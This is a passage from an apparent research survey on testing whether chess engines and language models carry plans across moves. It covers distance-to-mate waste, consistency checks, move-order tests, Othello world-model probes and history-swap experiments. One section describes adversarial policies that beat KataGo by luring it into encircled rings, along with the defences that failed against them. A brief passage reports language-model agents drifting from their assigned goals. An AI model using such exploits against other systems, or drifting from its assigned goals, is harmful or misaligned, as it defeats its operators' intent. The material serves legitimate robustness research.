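The lack of memory caused trouble in games the network had practically won. In one game against a human, the 9-million-parameter version could have forced mate in three by giving check with a knight on h6. It gave check on d6 instead, which forced mate in five. Either move wins, but on the next turn the network receives only the new position, with no record that it has begun a mate in five, and it may start a different one. Ruoss and colleagues report that their networks sometimes switch between mates like this, and that longer games give more chances for a mistake that turns a win into a draw or a loss.

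The training labels explain much of this. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and Ruoss and colleagues labelled every such case as 100 percent. The conversion formula also flattens large advantages. Going from 0 to 100 centipawns adds 9.1 points to the winning chance, but going from 1,000 to 1,500 adds only 2.1. The researchers then divided the scale into 128 equal bins, and the top bin starts at 99.2 percent, or about 1,316 centipawns. As a result, the labels barely distinguished a mate in three from a mate in five, or even from a 14-pawn advantage with no forced mate.

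Their workaround used Stockfish. If the network scored all of its top five moves above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. Stockfish therefore chooses some of the moves in the final stage of a won game, and an investigator studying whether the network itself keeps to a plan would have to switch the workaround off.

This drifting may not come from the lack of a plan, since better training labels might have fixed it without adding any memory. If quicker mates had received higher scores, a network that learned those scores accurately could have picked the quickest mate afresh on every move and finished the game. To win, a player needs either a plan or some way to tell from the board that it is getting closer to mate.

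Drifting may also have lowered the network's rating against bots. That rating was almost 600 points below its rating against humans, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest this is partly because humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on. They also suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely. A low Elo can therefore partly reflect drifting, but the rating alone cannot separate that effect from the others.

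### Where to look for persistence

A lasting plan is easiest to detect in positions where the engine scores several moves about the same. If one move is clearly best, a strong player will usually choose it with or without a plan. When moves are about equally good, such as moving the knight to g3 or e3, an earlier plan can more easily affect the choice.

An investigator can search for such positions by having an engine list its best few moves and keeping the positions where at least two moves serve different aims and score within about 10 centipawns of each other. The scores should stay close when the engine searches deeper. Clearing the engine's stored calculations before it evaluates each move also helps. Ruoss and colleagues did not clear them between moves of the same position, and they note that this made Stockfish's scores less accurate for the moves it examined first.

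Even when Stockfish rates two moves as equal, the model may have learned a strong preference for one of them, which it will then choose every time, whatever its earlier aim was. The investigator should therefore show the model each position many times without any history and keep the positions where its choices are divided. Mirror-image positions can help expose these fixed preferences.

Some evaluations are equal only because the scale is too coarse. For example, a mate in three and a slower mate in five both score 100 percent on Ruoss and colleagues' scale. Distinguishing them requires a finer measure, and an exact one exists for simple endgames.

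### Counting progress in endgames

Some endgame tables record the distance to mate, the number of moves the stronger side needs to mate against the best defence. These numbers come from exhaustive calculation, so they don't have the estimation errors of an ordinary engine score.

The ending of king, bishop and knight against a lone king suits this test well. The stronger side can force mate only in a corner of the colour the bishop moves on, which takes up to 33 moves with best play. The defender usually runs to a corner of the other colour, and the attacker must then drive the king along the edge of the board to a corner of the bishop's colour. Many moves keep the win without bringing mate closer, and on a scale that treats all forced mates alike, each of these moves has a loss of zero.

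With a distance table, the investigator can count what each move wastes. Let *D* be the distance to mate before the attacker's move and *D*′ the distance after it. The waste is

*w* = *D*′ + 1 − *D*,

which is 0 for the quickest move. If the defender always plays the best reply, a game that starts at distance *D*₀ and ends in mate lasts *D*₀ + Σ*w* moves. For example, a player who takes 41 moves to win from a position with mate in 28 has wasted 13. The fifty-move rule limits how much a player can waste. From a position with mate in 33, the attacker can afford to waste only 17 moves.

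A memoryless player that follows the table wastes no moves, so an efficient win doesn't prove that a model has a plan. A player that chooses at random among the moves that keep the win provides a baseline for how long the ending takes without guidance. A model that does much better than this baseline must have either a plan or some way to judge progress from the board.

When a player wastes moves can be more informative than how many it wastes. Two corners match the bishop's colour, at opposite ends of a diagonal, and a king in the centre may be equally far from both. A player that follows a slow but steady method wastes a few moves here and there, while one that heads for one corner and then the other wastes them in bursts, each time it changes direction. Such bursts are evidence against a persistent plan, provided the defender did not force the change. Their absence is weaker evidence for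 one, because once the king is near a corner, the position itself favours mating it there.

### When the engine is wrong

Larger positions have no exact tables, and even the strongest engines can misjudge them for a long time. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, which was using a network they had trained. Leela Chess Zero was losing but built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored the position at +7, a lead of seven pawns. Its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, but the game was a draw.

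Monroe and Chalmers's largest network evaluated the same position much better, assigning a probability of 76.3 percent to a draw and 92.8 percent to the only move that held it. Monroe and Chalmers read a score of +3 as a winning chance of over 99 percent, whereas the Lichess formula gives about 75 percent, presumably because engines win from such leads far more reliably than people do. Stockfish's evaluation was wrong for over 100 moves on either reading.

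An error like this could invalidate a test of persistence. The stronger side's moves would show almost no loss, while the game made no progress. An investigator who trusted the +3 would conclude that the player, like Ruoss and colleagues' network, was drifting in a won position, when there was no win to find. Comparing two engines of different kinds would have exposed this error, although two engines can still make the same mistake.

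Engines can also be slow to recognise a good long-term idea. In another game, Leela Chess Zero pushed a pawn to b4 and trapped White's rook on b3. Stockfish's score did not turn against White until several moves later. Scoring moves with Stockfish might therefore have penalised the pawn push, even if the player had planned the trap. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2, which made the trap impossible, their network's probability for the pawn push fell from 37 percent to under 5 percent. This is good evidence that the network responds to whether the trap works, but not that it keeps a plan from one move to the next.

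The same applies to their example of what they call long-term planning. In a famous game against Jan Timman, Nigel Short marched his king into Black's half while most of the pieces were still on the board. The network picks Short's move at each step. It learned from games that an engine played against itself, so it is unlikely to have copied the idea from human games. But each position already showed the results of Short's earlier moves, so a player with no memory could also find the next one.

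### What engine scores show about language models

Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 language models. They started a new conversation for each half-move, with no record of earlier moves. In it, the model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. They argue that this setting still requires long-term planning, because a model must consider how its move will affect later positions. But considering later positions is look-ahead, and a model in this setting cannot carry a plan from one move to the next unless the plan is visible on the board.

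Some models did well anyway. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won every game against an opponent that moved at random, in about 40 half-moves on average. At low effort, o3 earned an Elo of 758 against an engine of adjustable strength, compared with an average of about 611 for users of Chess.com. Stockfish's judgements of individual moves separated the models clearly:

| Model | Blunders | Best moves |
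|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.3% | 4.1% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 4.2% | 19.5% |

Many models could not finish games even against the random opponent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking reached the limit of 100 moves in 56.8 percent of its games, and one version of GPT-4 reached it in 97 percent. These models may have kept changing their method of winning, or they may not have had one. The engine scores can't show which, because Kolasani and colleagues gave every winning mate the same score of +1000 centipawns. An investigator would learn more by counting wasted moves in the simpler endings.

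In another experiment, the researchers gave two models the list of previous moves. The blunder rate of o4-mini at low effort fell from 11.2 to 1.6 percent, and that of Grok 3 Mini fell from 9.1 to 3.5 percent. These improvements may not come from remembering a plan, because a list of moves also helps a model work out where the pieces are. When the prompt included the board and the legal moves, o4-mini scored 96.7 percent against the random opponent without the history and 95.0 percent with it. Grok 3 Mini went from 71.7 to 66.7 percent. With only 30 games in each condition, these differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the history helped when the models were also given the position.

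Puzzle scores are just as easy to over-interpret. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter language model, only on positions paired with their best moves. The strongest version learned from 13.4 million pairs, nearly all from Lichess puzzles. Tang tested it on 300 puzzles with a forced mate in one, two or three moves and accepted any move that brought mate one move closer, a small-scale version of counting progress. KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6 percent of the positions and completely solved 74.5 percent of the puzzles. ChessGPT-Base, which is over a hundred times larger and was trained on games, annotations and chess websites, found a correct move in 27.9 percent of the positions and solved 16.1 percent of the puzzles.

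KinGPT solves whole puzzles about as often as it would if it answered each position independently. In that case, with an 84.6 percent chance of success in each position, it would solve 84.6 percent of the one-move puzzles, 71.6 percent of the two-move puzzles and 60.5 percent of the three-move puzzles. These rates average 72.2 percent, well within the 6.4-point margin of error around the actual result. The calculation is rough because some positions are harder than others, but it gives a baseline that a model would need to beat before an investigator treated its long solutions as a sign of anything more than independent answers.

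Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high benchmark scores of chess-trained language models. The results support the slightly weaker claim that pattern-matching is enough for such scores, because a larger model could reach the same score by a different method. Another version of KinGPT, trained on games between Stockfish and weaker versions of itself, found the right move in only 2.2 percent of the positions. Tang takes this to suggest that skill at puzzles may not come easily from game data. But that version had about 245 times fewer training positions, so the lack of data could explain much of the failure.

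Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, give newer results, from matches between models available in February 2026. Each pair played 40 games, and on every turn the models received both the current position and the full list of earlier moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* had named o3 as the best reasoning model at chess, but here two Google models finished well ahead of it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an Elo of 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 1297, against 1009 for o3 and 933 for GPT-5.2. (The scale sets the weakest model to 0, so these numbers aren't comparable with Lichess or Chess.com ratings.)

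Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also used Stockfish to follow each model's winning chance through its games. The models were roughly level in the opening and then drew apart, with the strongest ones steadily increasing their advantage into the endgame. A plan could produce this kind of curve, but so could small differences in move quality that add up over a game. If one memoryless player lost 10 centipawns fewer per move than another, its winning chance by the Lichess formula would be 59 percent after 10 moves, 68 percent after 20 and 81 percent after 40. These models did receive the history, so they could have been using it to carry a plan. Replaying the matches with only the current position would show whether they play worse without the history.

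## Checking consistency across equivalent positions

An investigator can find some of a model's mistakes without relying on engine scores, which can be wrong. They give the model two positions that are the same in every respect that matters and compare its answers. If its play follows from the situation on the board, the two evaluations should match and the moves should correspond. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

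Suppose *T* is a change that makes no difference to the game, such as reflecting the board from left to right when neither side can castle. For an evaluation *V* and a policy *P*, a consistent player satisfies

V(*T*(*s*)) = V(*s*) and P(*T*(*m*) | *T*(*s*)) = P(*m* | *s*),

where *T*(*m*) is the reflected move. For example, if *m* takes the king from b1 to b2, *T*(*m*) takes it from g1 to g2.

### Four checks on chess engines

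*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests Leela Chess Zero in four ways. The simplest check uses forced moves. When a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result, so the evaluation should stay the same. Another check rotates or reflects boards without pawns or castling rights, because only pawns and castling make the board's orientation matter. Position mirroring swaps White's and Black's roles and works in any position. The recommended-move check plays the engine's own choice, which should leave the expected result about the same if it is the best move.

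Leela's evaluations ran from −1 for a loss, through 0 for a draw, to 1 for a win. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
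| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures occurred in only 0.03 percent of the 400,000 positions, or about 120. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended moving a rook to e8. That move gave White a chance to checkmate, and after it was played, Leela's estimate for Black fell to zero.

The rates in different rows aren't directly comparable. For board transformations, Fluri and colleagues took the largest difference across several versions of each position, which gave every position more chances to fail. They also used random arrangements of pieces, because positions without pawns are rare in master games.

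Increasing search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes per position, cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random positions doesn't rule out serious weaknesses.

Stockfish also failed all four checks, but some of its inconsistencies may be due to shallow search. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two other studies of Stockfish. Méndez and colleagues tested more than 40,000 positions and found inconsistencies for every kind of equivalence they tried. Martin and colleagues reproduced these at the original depth of 10 half-moves, but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper. For each position, the inconsistencies disappeared beyond a certain depth. An investigator should therefore repeat any failed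 check with a longer search before attributing the failure to surface patterns.

### What the recommended-move check says about a line of play

The recommended-move check compares evaluations from one move to the next, so it can look like a test of whether an engine sticks to a plan. Let V(*s*) be the evaluation from White's side, and let *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ be the positions in a line where the engine chooses every move for both players. The total change in evaluation is

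V(*s*ₖ) − V(*s*₀) = Σ [V(*s*ᵢ) − V(*s*ᵢ₋₁)].

The check requires every term in the sum to be close to zero, but not exactly zero, because the result becomes less uncertain as the game goes on. Fluri and colleagues allow for changes of roughly 1/*N* when *N* half-moves remain, which is 0.025 with 40 half-moves to go. Small changes can also add up. Ten increases of 0.04 would each fall below a threshold of 0.05, but together they would move the evaluation by 0.4. Comparing the two ends of a line, as well as its neighbouring positions, can reveal this.

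However, the check compares only values, not the moves the engine expects to play. An engine that abandoned an attack for an equally good one on the other wing would pass. The network of Ruoss and colleagues would also pass as it switched from one forced mate to another, but it would fail where its evaluation reversed just after a sacrifice.

Passing the consistency check shows that the engine's estimates agree with each other along the line. To find out whether the engine follows that line, an investigator would have to save its principal variation at *s*₀ and count how many of those moves it later plays. Even a high count would not prove that the engine is following a plan, because an engine that starts afresh at each move will often find the same best line again.

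### Language models and rotated boards

Hu and colleagues ran similar checks on six language models from late 2025. They gave the models each position in FEN, a standard line of text that lists the pieces row by row, and the models returned a score in centipawns from White's side. For a left-right reflection, the gap between the scores for the position and its mirror image is |*E*(*P*) − *E*(*P*′)|. Swapping the colours should reverse the sign, so the gap becomes |*E*(*P*) + *E*(*P*′)|. If a model scores a position at +120 and its colour-swapped version at −70, the gap is 50. Hu and colleagues call the average gap the stability error. They also compared scores for the FEN text with scores for an English description that contained the same information.

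| Model | Colour swap | Reflection | FEN and English | Average distance from Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 217 | 181 | 48 | 362 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 199 | 196 | 62 | 330 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 368 | 95 | 36 | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 254 | 235 | 121 | 443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 777 | 747 | 261 | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 517 | 476 | 736 |

The models that agreed best with Stockfish were generally also the most consistent, so a small gap partly reflects general skill at evaluating positions. Some of each gap may also be noise, because Hu and colleagues asked for each evaluation only once. Asking the same question several times would show how much the answers vary by chance. Fluri and colleagues did this when testing language models on forecasting questions, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the strong inconsistencies between paraphrases.

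All six models did badly when Hu and colleagues rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees. No model scored the two positions within 300 centipawns of each other in more than 10.6 percent of the 500 pairs. The average gaps are misleading because they leave out pairs in which the model refused to answer or announced a mate. DeepSeek Chat's average rests on only 32 pairs. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap, 2,531 centipawns, but it gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs, so its average includes most of its failures.

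Many of these failures came from misreading the board. The models wrongly called rotated positions illegal 1,324 times, and 818 of those answers claimed that one side had more than one king, though every position had exactly one king of each colour. In most of these positions, the white king stood on one of Black's first two rows, where it rarely appears in real games. Some pairs also weren't fully equivalent, because 223 of the original positions allowed castling and their rotated versions couldn't, though Hu and colleagues kept only pairs that Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, so the results are weak evidence about models that work through a position in writing.

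### Unfamiliar positions and variants

An investigator can also change the game more drastically and see which skills the model keeps. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) took the positions collected by Ruoss and colleagues and removed those that only pawn promotion can produce, such as positions with three white queens. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best moves in the remaining positions, then tested it on the kinds of position they had removed and on stranger ones.

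| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's ability to make legal moves carried over much better than its ability to choose good ones. In the unfamiliar puzzles, all four of its illegal moves involved a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king to check. Many first moves are about equally good, so low agreement in the shuffled starting positions doesn't necessarily mean bad play. The network's choice there was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8 percent of the time, but a player has at most about 20 legal moves,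 so that isn't impressive.

Results from whole games were mixed. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings for the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffled start hurts them too, whereas Stockfish searches both games in the same way. The network came last at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king.

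This network doesn't remember earlier positions, so it can't tell when one has been repeated, and opponents easily get draws by repetition. Yet it made legal moves on more than 90 percent of boards unlike any in its training data.

### The same position by different routes

The openings 1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 Nf6 and 1. c4 e6 2. d4 d5 3. Nc3 Nf6 lead to the same position. A memoryless player receives the same input after both, so its move probabilities must be identical. But a language model that reads the game record receives two different texts and must derive the same position from each.

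One way to compare the model's move probabilities, *P* and *Q*, is the total variation distance:

D(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |P(*m*) − Q(*m*)|.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no move in common. In this invented example, White is about to make the fourth move.

| White's next move | After the first order | After the second order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to g5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
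| Pawn takes d5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Knight to f3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Pawn to e3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The differences add up to 0.20, so the distance is 0.10. Changing the move order shifts a tenth of the probability from one move to another.

A difference of 0.10 is real if the investigator can read the probabilities directly, but it is almost no evidence of a real difference if they estimate the probabilities by sampling 100 moves after each move order. Two batches of 100 moves drawn from the same distribution, with probabilities midway between those in the table, would differ by about 0.09 on average. With 10,000 moves in each batch, the average difference would fall to about 0.01.

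A real difference in predictions can arise even when a model trained to imitate people recognises the position correctly, because the move order gives evidence about who is playing. Players of different strengths prefer different openings, which is how the n-gram models of Zhong and colleagues could predict a player's rating group from the first few moves.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, avoid part of this problem by checking which continuations a model allows instead of how likely each one is. A game's legal moves depend only on its current state, so two sequences that lead to the same state must have the same legal continuations. The paper uses a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high to show that checking only the next move isn't enough. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without tracking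 the board, will nearly always make a legal move, because a move is illegal only when the column is full.

For Othello, they simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two of the games had reached. For each board, they gave a model one of two move histories that led to it and sampled 30 continuations to the end of the game, using only moves to which the model assigned a probability above 1 percent. The model failed if any move in those continuations had a probability of 1 percent or less after the other history.

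On this test, an existing model trained on championship games scored 0.00, and another trained on synthetic games of random legal moves scored 0.98. A companion test measured what share of the continuations that distinguish two different boards each model recognised. The championship model scored 0.27, and the model trained on synthetic games scored 1.00.

A score of 0.00 may be less bad than it sounds, because the test is strict. If a move has a probability of 1.1 percent after one history and 0.9 percent after the other, the model fails, even if the total variation distance is only 0.002. A model of expert play also gives very low probabilities to bad moves, whether or not they are legal.

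Vafa and colleagues found stronger evidence in a different experiment, where they occasionally replaced a model's move with a random legal one. With a 1 percent chance of replacement at each move, the championship model's share of fully legal games fell from 100 to 66 percent. An Othello game has about 60 moves, so roughly 45 percent of the games would contain a replacement, and about three quarters of those included an illegal move. With a 10 percent chance, only 5 percent of games stayed legal. The synthetic model stayed at 96 percent or higher throughout, but the championship model evidently stopped tracking the board correctly when play became unusual.

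In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and concluded, more optimistically, that all of them learn the layout of the board from sequences of moves. The two results are compatible, because a model can represent the board well in ordinary games and still fail to track it in unusual ones.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, looked for the same property in a chess model. They trained a 12-layer language model on the moves of 94 million Lichess games and collected board positions that occurred after at least ten different move sequences. They compared the model's activations at the end of each sequence using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

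In every layer, activations were more alike for games that reached the same board than for randomly chosen games, by about half to one standard deviation in the early layers and more than five in some of the last. Davis and colleagues conclude that the model's internal state depends on the board and not on the moves that led to it, but their test supports only the weaker claim that the state depends heavily on the board. Two games that reach the same position also tend to share many of their moves, which would make their activations more alike. A fairer comparison would use games with nearly the same moves but different final boards. The activations for the same board were also similar rather than identical, and the remaining difference could hold information about earlier moves or an earlier aim.

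### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Rare inconsistencies matter more once an opponent learns how to cause them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

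The attack won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The attack still won 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million steps. The attacking program otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs. Human experts have used the same trick to beat several other superhuman programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The win rates below are for defenders using 65,536 steps of search per move.

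| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made positions containing rings | Larger, oblong rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attacks | Rings with a very small group inside | 42% |
| A transformer network instead of a convolutional one | Rings on crowded boards | 78% |

The trained defenders learned to beat the attacks they had practised against, but they did not learn that the new rings were the same in the respects that mattered. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the variations subtle and no harder to defend against. Fluri and colleagues looked for this kind of consistency failure, but here it is large enough to decide whole games.

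KataGo's developer had suggested that the cause might be convolutional networks, which build up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. The transformer's losses are evidence against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program is left with such gaps when it trains only against copies of itself. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81 percent of games at 512 steps of search, but in only 4 percent at 4,096.

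KataGo examines future moves explicitly, so its failures also show that an inconsistent player can still look ahead. The quality of its search depends on how accurately it evaluates the positions it reaches.

### How a player without a plan can pass

Once the investigator has ruled out noise, shallow search and pairs that aren't truly equivalent, failing these checks suggests that a model's answers depend partly on surface patterns. Passing suggests that the model evaluates the position soundly, but it isn't evidence that the model follows a plan.

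In endings with only a few pieces, a simple program can pass every check without looking ahead or remembering anything. Before each move, it generates every equivalent version of the board and keeps the one whose description comes first in alphabetical order. It looks up that version in a table of perfect play and translates the move back to the original board. Its evaluations never change under rotation, reflection or an exchange of colours. They also stay the same after forced and recommended moves, because the table contains the exact result of best play. Move order makes no difference because it isn't part of the program's input. The synthetic Othello model shows the same for a trained network. It learned from random moves, which serve no aim, and scored 0.98.

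A player with a lasting plan might do worse on the move-order check than one that plays move by move, because plans carried over from different histories would lead it to choose different moves on the same board. But poor tracking of the board and guesses about the players' strength can produce the same difference, so the investigator needs histories that suggest different aims but are otherwise as similar as possible.

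## Testing whether an earlier aim shapes later moves

An investigator can turn the move-order check into a test for plans by choosing two histories that lead to the same board but in which White seems to pursue different aims. If the model's next move depends on which history it received, something other than the board has influenced it.

### Swapping the history

Suppose White has advanced pawns to g4 and h3 on the kingside and to a3 and b4 on the queenside. White made the queenside moves first in one history and the kingside moves first in the other. White can now continue on the kingside by pushing a pawn to g5 or on the queenside by pushing a pawn to b5, and an engine rates the two moves about equally.

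Call the kingside attack aim A and the queenside advance aim B. Let P(A | *s*, *h*) be the total probability that the model gives to moves serving A in position *s* after history *h*. Over *N* positions, the estimate of carry-over is

C = (1/*N*) Σ [P(A | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) − P(A | *s*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)],

where *a*ᵢ is the history that suggests A and *b*ᵢ the one that suggests B. A memoryless player's probabilities don't depend on *h*, so the two terms are equal and C is exactly zero. If both histories end with the same two moves by each side, an n-gram model that uses four half-moves also scores zero. The histories must agree on castling rights, repetitions and the count for the fifty-move rule too, because these belong to the position.

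In an invented example, the model chooses a move that serves A in 62 percent of 400 positions after the kingside history, and in 41 percent of another 400 after the queenside history. The difference is 0.21, with a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.41 × 0.59/400) = 0.035.

The difference is six times its standard error, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.14 to 0.28.

Using the same 400 positions for both histories gives a more precise answer. Suppose the model chooses an A move after both histories in 149 positions, only after the kingside history in 99, only after the queenside history in 15, and after neither in 137. The rates are still 62 and 41 percent, but the standard error falls to 0.025. Without pairing, the investigator would need about 800 positions per history to do as well. Pairing helps because some positions favour a kingside move whatever happened before, and this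 preference cancels out when the investigator subtracts one answer from the other. (Positions from the same game still need the correction for groups.)

A positive C shows that the history affects the model's moves, but not that an aim does. The model might tend to keep moving pieces it has moved recently. The investigator can distinguish between these explanations by blocking the aim. If the aim is to bring a knight to f5, the extra preference for moves towards f5 should disappear once Black covers the square, while a habit of moving the knight should remain.

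The investigator also supplied the aim in these histories. A model that keeps pursuing it can pick up an aim from a game record, but may not be able to form its own. To test whether it does, the investigator needs histories of games the model played itself.

### Skill and style

A game record contains clues about the player as well as the plan. A model trained to predict human moves can use these clues, as the n-gram models of Zhong and colleagues did.

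Suppose weak players push the g-pawn in 62 percent of the positions above and strong players in 41 percent, regardless of what they did earlier in the game. If the kingside histories came from weak players and the queenside histories from strong ones, a model that estimated only player strength would produce the whole difference of 0.21.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recent history helps predict human moves. The researchers trained versions of a 5-million-parameter network on fast games from Lichess. Every version received the current position and both players' ratings, but the number of past positions varied. They tested the network on 884,049 positions, excluding the first ten moves of each game and moves made under severe time pressure.

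| Past positions included | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% |
| 7 | 55.4% |
| 31 | 55.4% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.1 points, so the 1.4-point gain is real. It is nearly as large as the 1.7 points that Monroe and colleagues gained by making the network about sixteen times bigger.

One reason Monroe and colleagues give for including past positions is that human players form plans. If there is one past position per half-move, seven are enough to show the Ruy Lopez knight travelling from b1 to d2 and f1 before it goes to g3. But the gain from including them was largest for low-rated players and shrank steadily as ratings rose. The researchers think the history probably helps by giving information about the player. The network was already given both players' ratings, so this information would have to be more specific than overall strength, such as a player's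 habits. Monroe and colleagues also cite McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who could reliably identify individual players from a few of their games.

The pattern across ratings doesn't rule out plans. A beginner who keeps trying to checkmate on f7 after Black has covered the square would also be easier to predict from earlier moves. Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. The inputs that Monroe and colleagues list for this network don't include castling rights or whether a player can capture *en passant* (a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opposing pawn advances two squares). The version without history therefore lacked this information about the current position, some of which past positions could supply.

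To control for skill, the investigator can take both histories from the same player, or from one engine at a fixed strength, and match them for opening and average centipawn loss. They can then train a classifier to estimate ratings from the moves and check that its estimates are about the same for both sets. Alternatively, they can collect both kinds of history from strong and weak players and calculate C separately at each level. If the model responds only to skill, C will be near zero within each level.

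Style is harder to control for, because a kingside attack is itself evidence that the player likes attacking. The investigator can reduce this problem by choosing two aims that suit the same kind of player, such as bringing a knight to f5 through g3 or through e3. The investigator can also add histories in which White has already completed a kingside attack, perhaps by winning a pawn there. These contain the same evidence of an attacking style but no unfinished plan. If the model is as likely to push the g-pawn after these histories as after those with an unfinished attack, style is enough to explain the push.

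### Handovers, detours and rival goals

Three variants of the test use aims that emerge in the model's own play.

In a handover, the investigator lets the model play until its moves favour one of two roughly equal aims, then gives the position to a copy of the model without the history. The original and the copy each play on from that position many times against the same opponent. If the copy pursues the aim as often as the original does, the position alone is enough to explain the pursuit. If the original pursues it more often, its memory of the earlier play also influenced its moves.

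The copy might do worse merely because it has never had to play without a history. One way around this is to train the model as Monroe and colleagues did. They hid a random amount of the history in 5 percent of cases, so that the network would also learn to handle positions with little or none. An investigator who can't retrain the model can instead give the copy a different history that leads to the same board but suggests no particular aim.

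*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes a test close to a handover in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. The agent combined a language model with a separate store of its commitments, which the researchers could switch off. The agent never abandoned its goal with the store on, but with it off, the agent departed from the plan it would otherwise have followed at essentially every point of comparison, of which there were up to 394 in a single run. A separate measure of the agent's errors stayed at zero in both cases.

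The change from 0 to 100 percent comes from one game and only two usable runs without the store. The researchers had also built the store to hold commitments. The result is good evidence that this agent's persistence depended on the store, and it doesn't show that the language model could keep to a plan without one.

In a detour test, the investigator keeps the model's history but forces it off course. Once the model has started moving a knight towards g3 instead of e3, the investigator replaces one of its moves with another legal move that leaves both routes open, and counts how often the model returns to its original route. A memoryless player will also return if the position favours that route, so the two routes must be equally good after the detour. The investigator should also run the model from the same position with a history that shows no preference between the routes.

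Forcing a move can itself disrupt the model's play. The Othello model trained on championship games began to make illegal moves when Vafa and colleagues occasionally replaced its choices with random ones. A model that no longer represents the board accurately may fail to resume a plan for that reason alone, so the investigator should check that its moves remain legal and about as good as before.

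The length of the detour may matter as well. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) had agents work on an instrumental goal before returning to their assigned one, in tasks that weren't games. After a longer instrumental phase, the goals the agents stated at the end were further from the assigned goal, and their measured drift was greater. The longest runs exceeded 140,000 tokens, the small pieces of text a language model processes. A chess model might likewise resume a plan after one forced move but not after ten.

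In a rival-goal test, the investigator waits until the model has taken up one of two equal aims and then makes the other slightly better. In chess, they can choose replies for Black that improve White's queenside chances by 10, 20 or 40 centipawns. A player with a persistent plan should need a larger advantage to switch aims than a memoryless player with no fixed preference, which should switch as soon as it can detect any advantage.

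A fixed preference for kingside play would also delay the switch, so the investigator should run the test in both directions. Suppose the model switches only when the other side is 30 centipawns better, whichever side it started on. It then keeps its original aim when the two sides are equal, and a fixed preference for one side can't explain that result in both directions.

### How people behave in these tests

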